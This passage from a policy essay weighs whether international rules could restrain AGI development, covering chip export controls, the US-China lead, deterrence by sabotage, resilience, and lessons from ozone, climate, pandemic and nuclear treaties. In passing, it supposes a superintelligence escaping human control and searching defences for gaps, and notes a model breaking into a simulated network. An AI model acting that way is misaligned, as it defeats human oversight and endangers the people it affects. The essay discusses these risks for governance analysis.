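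The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act exempts military systems and mostly leaves out models that companies use only in-house. A company could also keep a model off the European market and go on developing it elsewhere.

Most of these faults do little to support the second premise because legislators could fix them, and the premise depends on a limit that no redrafting could remove. Jurisdiction is one such limit, since California cannot send auditors to a laboratory in Beijing, and Brussels cannot inspect a Chinese or American military project. The fear of falling behind foreign rivals is another.

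A sceptic can answer that the most advanced laboratories are American, not Chinese. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. If so, American law alone could cover the most capable systems, and the problem would be national for now. This argument holds only while the United States keeps its lead, which the US government is trying to extend by restricting chip exports.

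### Export controls on chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

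The controls seem to be slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. They said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation is one way to make up for a shortage of chips, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated forms of it.

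But enforcement depends on politics. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a break with Beijing.

Export controls also restrain only one side. They may delay a Chinese AGI, but they don't make American companies build theirs more carefully. They lower the risk of catastrophe only if the Americans use the extra time to improve safety rather than extend their lead.

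### How long a lead would have to last

Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

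By December the American lead looked much wider. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model on one widely used index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with 47 points, while the leading American model had 65. The firm that runs the index had made its tests harder in October, and the same Chinese model had ranked fourth on the older version, so the size of the lead depends a good deal on the test. Public rankings may also understate the lead, because American companies use some of their strongest models only internally.

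If American companies stopped just short of a level they considered dangerous, a rival seven months behind would catch up in seven months at its current pace. The rival would then decide whether anyone went further.

Slowing down would make the lead last longer than stopping would. Call the lead g months, and let s and r be the new speeds of the leader and the rival, as fractions of the pace they previously shared. As long as r is greater than s, the rival catches up after

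g ÷ (r − s) months.

If the leader slowed to half speed and the rival did not slow, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. If the rival slowed to three quarters of its earlier speed, the lead would last 32 months. This calculation is crude, because catching up is often easier than leading, and a spy who stole the leader's model would end the lead immediately. But it shows that the rival's speed during a slowdown can matter more than the size of the initial lead.

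tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same point. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The second part would shrink if American progress slowed, and better security could shrink it further. *America First* also considers it very plausible that slowing American laboratories would slow openly released models elsewhere, though it credits Chinese engineers with techniques that American laboratories now use. Chinese developers have far less computing power of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

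The United States could slow its AI development fairly safely for several months, and perhaps for two or three years if the slowdown were partial and security were good. That might be long enough to improve testing or negotiate with China. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to control superintelligence, and if it takes decades, the slowdown would probably be too short.

### Deterrence by sabotage

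Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. Fear of sabotage could then restrain both sides without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting a model in training to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that states may drift into this standoff by default.

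Deterrence works best when each side knows what would provoke an attack and can see whether the other has done it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Cold War satellites could photograph missile silos, but a better training method leaves little visible evidence. *Refining MAIM*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not set a project back far enough for the threat to be credible. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw a drawback to precise limits on automated AI research, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual danger.

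A working system of deterrence could still be dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would slow AI but not halt it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and so lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. Most estimates put the American lead at about several months. Threats also deter only people who know they are doing something provocative. If both governments wrongly thought a system was safe, neither would sabotage it.

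In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should try to stabilise the standoff. MIRI agrees that states will act. However, stabilising the standoff would probably require agreements. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Governments that wanted clear red lines for AI would have to tell each other what they were and allow some way of checking, which is already a modest form of common rules.

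### Making societies more resilient

Countries could also prepare for AI built elsewhere by repairing insecure software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, storing vaccines and protective equipment, and making sure power grids can run when computers fail. None of these measures requires a rival's consent, and each helps by itself, much as cutting emissions does. Good defences also make weaker attackers less dangerous. The simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would probably have been harder to break into.

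Defenders have to work quickly. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. So about four months after a company first shows that its model can do something dangerous, the public may have a similar model, with no company monitoring how people use it. That is enough time to fix important software but not to build a vaccine factory.

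Resilience helps much less if people lose control of a superintelligence. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay written for a survey on resilience, criticises the survey's questions for assuming that humanity will survive. Defences against a plague work partly because a virus cannot study them, but a superintelligence could keep looking for gaps in them. Vaccines and backup generators would not help people overthrow a dictator with an AI army either. Resilience is therefore a good answer to much of the danger from misuse, but not to the outcomes that worry supporters most.

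### Global does not have to mean universal

Yudkowsky says a ban must be effective everywhere, but it can be effective in a country that never agreed to it. Iceland, his own example, makes no advanced AI chips, so a data centre there depends on foreign suppliers. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the United States, China and the main suppliers agreed on limits, they could deny chips to any country that refused to follow those limits, provided they could track where the chips went. They would then have much less need to threaten air strikes.

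Only the American and Chinese governments would have to agree to restrain nearly all the strong AI companies, so the task is easier than it would seem from the number of companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

A pact without China would be easier to negotiate. It could cover the countries where companies build today's frontier models but would leave out their closest rival, so members could safely hold back only while their lead lasted. If China joined, the pact would probably cover most of the near-term danger of losing control of AGI, because hardly anyone else could assemble enough chips. It would cover less of the danger from misuse, since people have already downloaded capable models and no government can recall them. Its coverage would also shrink as better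 algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips and as more countries learned to make chips. The founding members would then have to recruit more countries or limit smaller and smaller projects.

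## What treaties on trade, ozone, climate and health have achieved

Even a small pact among the states that make AI chips and build frontier models would reduce the danger only if its members complied with it and it changed what they did. The third premise is that common rules could achieve this, although earlier regimes have a poor record on average. The treaty on the ozone layer, however, succeeded almost completely, and the reasons are fairly well understood.

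### The broadest review

Steven Hoffman, director of the Global Strategy Lab at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year effort to find out whether treaties work. He explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. The team pooled the 82 better studies and published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

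Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some seem to have backfired. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including a rise in child labour. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

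The original studies measured very different things, so the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error. A high value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result. But a tiny effect can also have a high Z-statistic if the data are plentiful, so the statistic does not measure how much good a treaty did. Other researchers pooled many studies to estimate the size of the effect on trade, and found that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) raises trade between members by about 23% on average, and trade between members and outsiders by about 14%.

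Hoffman's team also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. That is discouraging for the mildest proposals on AGI, such as an observatory or incident reporting, which would provide transparency without penalties. But the finding only suggests that penalties help and cannot establish it, because so few of the treaties had them. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, only two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. There are few others to study, as Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* cites a list of just five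 agreements with international enforcement, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to be more effective, perhaps because each additional country wants some clause softened. This is mildly encouraging for AGI, since an agreement could start with a handful of states. Studies found the largest effects when a state signed a treaty, much smaller ones when it ratified, and none when the treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the law does, but governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change.

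Trade treaties also allow a form of retaliation that other fields cannot easily copy. If a country breaks the rules by raising its tariffs, the countries it hurts can raise theirs, which punishes the offender and often pleases voters at home. A government cannot usefully respond to torture abroad by torturing people itself. With AGI, the obvious way to retaliate would be to restart one's own dangerous project, but that would increase the risk for everyone, so a treaty would need some other penalty, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips. Even the trade regime has weakened. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases because the United States blocks new appointments, so a country that loses a dispute can stall by appealing.

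### Why treaty effects are hard to measure

Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that already plan to open their markets are more likely to join a trade agreement. If researchers simply compare members with non-members, they will attribute to the treaty changes that would have happened anyway. They try to correct for this, but they cannot observe everything that makes a government willing to sign.

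*Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested how often statistical models show treaty effects that are probably spurious. It added WTO membership, as a placebo, to 94 models from 16 published studies of matters that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" about a third of the time, more than three times as often as expected by chance. Joining the WTO appeared to raise life expectancy by about 2%. A treaty on trade in endangered species gave similar results. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

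Chaudoin and his co-authors expect this bias to make treaties look better than they are, which casts doubt on the positive findings on trade. It can also make treaties look worse, because human rights treaties will seem to cause repression if the most repressive governments are keen to sign them. Selection also doesn't prove that a treaty has no effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract states that were likely to comply and still restrain them once they have joined.

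Estimates of a treaty's effect also depend on the method used. Down To Earth lists the 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides among the treaties that did less well in Hoffman's review. But economists who re-examined Sofia and two similar air-pollution protocols with newer techniques concluded that the protocols had directly caused sizeable cuts in emissions. Comparing members with non-members works badly for the most popular treaties, because hardly any countries remain outside them. Hoffman's review included only treaties between more than two countries, so its averages do not cover a deal between the United States and China alone.

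High compliance can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway, much as most drivers would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so they expected deep treaties to need strong enforcement.

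Their main opponents were the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who thought that states usually break treaties because the terms are unclear or they lack the means to comply. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that writing sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time". Their view implies that an AGI regime should focus on clear rules and technical help. Downs and his colleagues' argument implies that these would not be enough, because a serious limit on AGI would require a great sacrifice from the countries closest to building it.

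Hoffman's review is therefore a reason to expect little from a typical treaty, especially one without penalties, but a poor guide to how any particular treaty will perform. Individual regimes are more informative because we can see what each required, who bore the cost and what happened when someone cheated.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after about nine months of formal negotiation and before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

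The damage from ozone loss would include skin cancer, cataracts and poorer harvests. This threat was grave but not existential, and it frightened people in rich countries with fair-skinned populations. Those countries also made most of the CFCs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans would far exceed its costs, and that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. The most powerful country in a negotiation is very rarely in that position, and it gave the United States much less reason to leave the cuts to others.

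The Montreal Protocol began modestly, with 24 countries and the European Community agreeing to cut CFCs by half over 12 years. Members have since amended it five times to add chemicals and adjusted it six times to speed up the phase-outs. Every country has now joined, and the world has almost stopped using the nearly 100 substances it covers.

A few large chemical companies made most CFCs. The biggest, DuPont, had opposed strict limits for years, but by the late 1980s it expected to sell substitutes, often at higher prices. Consumers lost very little, since a refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. Poorer countries had a stronger objection, because they had done little of the damage and would have to pay for new equipment. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol therefore agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of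 switching. Poorer countries also got about ten years longer to meet each deadline. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once they knew the money was coming.

The protocol also discouraged countries from staying outside by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Once the largest economies had joined, a non-member could sell these goods only to a shrinking group of other non-members. It could not attract CFC factories either, because they would have had few customers. The threat of these restrictions was enough that members hardly ever had to use them. Trager's proposed International AI Organisation would use trade restrictions in the same way.

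Members of the Montreal Protocol used both help and pressure when a country admitted that it would not comply. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. It is hard to tell whether the funding, which the Chayeses could cite for their view, did more to end production than the export limits, which Downs could cite for his.

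The most serious known cheating came later and involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. The protocol had banned nearly all production of it from 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012, so someone was probably making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise in global emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their level before the cheating.

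This is one of the best cases of independent verification under any treaty, since scientists discovered the problem without having to enter a Chinese factory. But they took about five years to notice it, and the violators were small companies breaking their own government's rules. Beijing lost little by closing them. The episode doesn't show what would happen if a great power secretly broke a treaty because it thought its security required it.

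Some of the Montreal Protocol's success might have come without it. The United States, for example, banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. But it's hard to believe that nearly every country would have given up nearly every use without the protocol's fund and trade restrictions. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by about 2066, with Antarctica last. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol has probably slowed global warming more than any climate treaty.

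### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators tried to copy the Montreal Protocol. In 1992 they agreed on a framework convention with a broad aim, and in 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol. It set binding targets for rich countries, which required them to emit about 5% less on average between 2008 and 2012 than in 1990. Developing countries, including China, had no targets.

All 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol for the whole of its first commitment period met their targets, although nine did so only by buying credits for emission cuts elsewhere. Russia and its neighbours met theirs easily because Soviet industry had collapsed after 1990. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions kept rising. Kyoto is a strong example of what Downs and his colleagues warned about, that high compliance may only show that a treaty required little change.

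Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the difference in the following period, plus another 30%. But this penalty applied only to countries that stayed in the treaty. Canada was heading for a large overshoot, so it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and it avoided the penalty. The amendment that set targets for 2013 to 2020 took legal effect on the last day of 2020. Researchers who have compared members with non-members disagree about whether Kyoto cut emissions slightly or not at all.

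Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments no longer negotiate their targets. Each writes its own pledge and reports on its progress, and nobody can penalise it for falling short. Nearly every country was willing to join on these terms, but the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. President Trump has also ordered the country's withdrawal from the parent convention.

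Global greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment, reports that emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. The assessment's own summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Current pledges would cut global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after decades above that level, would require a cut of 45%.

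The pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Early scenarios without climate policy had reached 4°C or more, so the outlook has improved, but it's much less clear how much of that is due to treaties. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that 63 of the 69 large emission cuts in individual countries or industries between 2000 and 2020 came within two years of a new or stricter climate policy, which is good evidence that policies work. Treaties may have encouraged some of these policies, but governments also subsidised solar panels and batteries to create jobs, clean their air and import less fuel. Growth in solar capacity since 2013 has been seven times what forecasters expected in 2015.

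Fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy when climate talks began, and replacing them was expensive. Every country benefits from others' emissions cuts even if it makes none itself, and neither Kyoto nor Paris restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got less help than they thought fair. States could see quite well that others were doing too little, so measuring emissions was never the main obstacle, but they had no agreed way to respond.

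### Health rules and the pandemic talks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. A major revision took effect in 2007, and further amendments followed in September 2025. A government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak might become an international emergency. It must also maintain laboratories and surveillance that can detect such outbreaks, and it must have scientific grounds for travel restrictions that go beyond WHO advice. The regulations contain no penalties, and WHO cannot send inspectors into a country without its consent.

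COVID-19 exposed all of these weaknesses. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health authority's public statement, not from a formal notification. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai let a colleague in Australia publish one without official permission. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. Many governments then did little for a month, and most later restricted travel without regard to WHO's recommendations. No state was penalised under the regulations.

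The incentives to report may have been even worse than the enforcement. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new variant, which WHO named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa had reported promptly, as the regulations required, and lost much of its tourist season as a result. An AI regime that relied on governments or companies to report their own accidents could have the same problem, because reporting an accident might bring shutdowns and lawsuits that staying silent would avoid.

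Governments responded to the pandemic by negotiating a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any state. States cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that come from studying them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. They had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced a new target of May 2027.

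The annex is supposed to settle a bargain in which poorer countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and drug companies would reserve part of their vaccines and medicines for WHO to distribute. Each side fears that it will keep its part of the bargain and the other will not. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The United States will not take part because it left WHO in January 2026.

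Pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory, and no government wants another, but that was not enough to produce a strong pandemic treaty. Governments have to pay for preparation now, while the benefit comes at an unknown date, and political interest fell as COVID-19 receded. The same could happen after a frightening AI accident. A crisis may create an opportunity for a year or two, and negotiators can easily miss it if they have no draft ready.

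### Do shared goals matter more than details?

David Manheim, a researcher who followed the pandemic talks for five years, drew a different lesson from them in March 2026. He argued that strong treaties begin with clear goals that most parties share, and that the rules come out of the negotiations. This was his reply to people who object to an AI treaty, as many often do, because nobody knows what its rules would be. In his view, the pandemic treaty failed because governments called for one in 2021 without agreeing on what it was for. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted better supply chains or money for health systems. The resulting treaty combined everyone's requests but contained almost no firm commitments. He contrasted this with nuclear arms, where the wish to avoid war guided decades of separate treaties even though early plans to settle everything at once had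 failed.

Manheim thinks the goal for superintelligence is already clear: nobody builds it until we are sure it is safe. He thinks we can decide later which chips to track and where to set the limits. His conditions are that the parties face a common risk and can check and enforce what they agree to.

The Montreal Protocol fits his argument well. The first version covered few chemicals and cut them by only half, and its members worked out most of the present rules later. If they had waited for a complete plan in 1987, they might have signed nothing. Yet governments did not fully share the goal at the start. European governments with large CFC producers resisted deep cuts, then accepted them as the science became clearer and substitutes became available.

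Climate is a harder case for Manheim. Nearly every government accepted the aim of preventing dangerous warming in 1992, and in 2015 they agreed on a temperature limit. Few treaties have had a clearer goal. Manheim could say that governments agreed on the temperature they wanted but not on what to stop, since their annual conferences did not call for a move away from fossil fuels until 2023. That is a fair reply, but it makes the test much stricter. A shared goal would then have to include an activity that everyone is willing to give up, and agreeing on that settles much of the question of who pays.

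The pandemic annex raises a similar doubt. Negotiators have been arguing about definitions and laboratories, details that decide which companies must give up products and which countries must give up samples. Much of the Montreal Protocol's success also came from two details, its fund and its trade restrictions. Manheim is right that an AI treaty need not have its compute thresholds ready before talks begin, but negotiators would need to know early on what reluctant states would gain by joining and lose by staying out.

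His account of the AI goal is also too optimistic. Governments might all agree that nobody should build a superintelligence that escapes control, but many of their officials and advisers doubt that superintelligence is coming, and others think their own country could build it safely. That is closer to where governments stood on climate in 1992 than to an agreed decision to stop.

### How AGI compares

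The three regimes differ in several ways that seem to explain their results, but three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. An AGI treaty would also combine these features in a way that none of the three did.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Pandemics | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers to control | Yes | No | No, outbreaks can start anywhere | Yes, while training needs scarce chips |
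| Cheap substitute for the dangerous thing | Yes, within a few years | Not at first, increasingly now | No | Only partly |
| Leading powers gain from restraint | Yes | Disputed | Yes, but reporting is costly | Disputed |
| Outsiders lose by staying out | Yes, through trade | No | No | Possible, through chips |
| Compensation for reluctant states | Yes | Too little, in poorer countries' view | Still under negotiation | Possible, through access to AI |
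| Outsiders can detect cheating | Yes, after several years | Mostly | Often late | Partly, by watching data centres |
| Time to correct a weak first treaty | Yes | Some | Little once an outbreak starts | Perhaps none |

AGI looks most like the ozone case in its supply chain. A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, just as a few once made most CFCs, so the states that host them could withhold chips from countries outside a treaty. Those states could also offer treaty members cheap access to safe AI, as the Multilateral Fund offered new refrigerators. The treaty would then have the kind of penalties and rewards that Kyoto and the health regulations lacked.

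The lack of a substitute is probably the greatest difference between AGI and the chemicals that the ozone treaty restricted. Narrower AI systems might deliver many of the medical and scientific benefits that people expect from AGI, and a treaty that left them legal would require states to give up much less. But a government that wants AGI in order to dominate its rivals wants the general and powerful abilities that a treaty would restrict, whereas the choice of refrigerant had little military importance. Weapons treaties are a better guide to how states behave when restraint might make them less secure.

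Members of the Montreal Protocol also had time to strengthen a treaty that began too weak, because ozone was disappearing over decades. Each new measurement gave them a reason to tighten the rules. If AI research speeds up as Bengio fears, there might be no time to fix a first treaty that covered too little. An AGI agreement could still begin modestly, but its rules would need to tighten automatically as systems become more capable, without waiting for every member to negotiate and ratify an amendment.

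## What treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have achieved

A government that obeys a weapons treaty while a rival cheats may lose a war. In 1946, the first attempt to put nuclear weapons under common rules was also the most ambitious.

### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. Some scientists wanted a world government to control them. American officials were considering a narrower plan that David Lilienthal and advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted in March. The group thought inspection alone would fail because the same mines, reactors and enrichment plants can supply either power stations or bombs. If every country ran its own facilities, inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended.

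Lilienthal's group proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous activities, from mining uranium to making plutonium, and leave countries free to pursue safe ones such as medical research. Inspectors would have a much simpler job, since anyone else who ran an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, other countries would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

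The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN in June 1946. He had added guaranteed punishment for countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

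The Baruch Plan may never have had a chance. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners run mines and factories in a closed country. The terms also made the plan easy to refuse, because the United States would have kept its monopoly throughout the transition and its knowledge of how to build bombs permanently. In July 1946, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

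Under Bilge's draft AI treaty, only a joint international laboratory could build the largest permitted models, which is much the same idea as Lilienthal's authority. It would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. An American government would probably want to keep its lead until the controls worked, and a Chinese one might see that as a trap. America's lead in AI is smaller than its nuclear lead was in 1946, which may make a bargain easier. But an AGI authority would have to absorb or close parts of some very valuable companies, whereas in 1946 there was hardly any nuclear industry to take over.

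### The bargain of 1970

Twenty years later, the superpowers pursued a much less ambitious goal. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had surprised them both, and they began working together to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The result was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so they could keep theirs. Every other member promised never to acquire one and to let inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, the five promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the other countries thought this unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE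 NPT AT 50*.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no penalty for violations. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Even so, more than 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

A pact that let today's leading AI powers keep their most capable systems while other countries went without them would be unequal in the same way as the NPT. The NPT is evidence that many countries will accept such terms if they get something useful in return and expect their neighbours to accept them too.

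### Inspections before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. They also install seals and cameras to detect any removal of material between visits. Until 1991, they looked almost entirely at what countries had declared.

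Iraq passed International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections while it worked on a bomb, partly in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited. The 1991 Gulf War, fought over Kuwait, stopped the programme, and inspectors found it only after Iraq lost. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb. Some experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

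In response, the IAEA's board affirmed between 1991 and 1993 that inspectors must verify that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a country reports on much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors also take swabs from walls and equipment, because enrichment leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. More than 130 countries have concluded such a protocol, but nobody can force the others to. The agency also largely missed a reactor that Syria was building at Al-Kibar until Israel bombed it in 2007.

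It is encouraging that governments greatly strengthened the inspections without rewriting the NPT, but they took 21 years to find the weakness and needed a war to do it. An AI agreement whose inspectors visited only registered data centres would start with the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The number has since risen from four to nine: the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. CSIS notes that dozens of countries have the money and skill to build nuclear weapons.

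The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy forecast and the nine that exist is a poor measure of what the NPT achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger, and his forecast may have been wrong. Countries that never wanted a bomb also lost little by promising not to build one. Some scholars therefore think the treaty mainly separated countries by what they already intended, the same selection problem that makes trade treaties hard to judge.

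The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study covering 1970 to 2000. They could not directly observe how willing a government was to bind itself, so they inferred it from its record of joining other treaties. They then compared NPT members with non-members that seemed about equally willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so selection did not seem to account for the whole difference.

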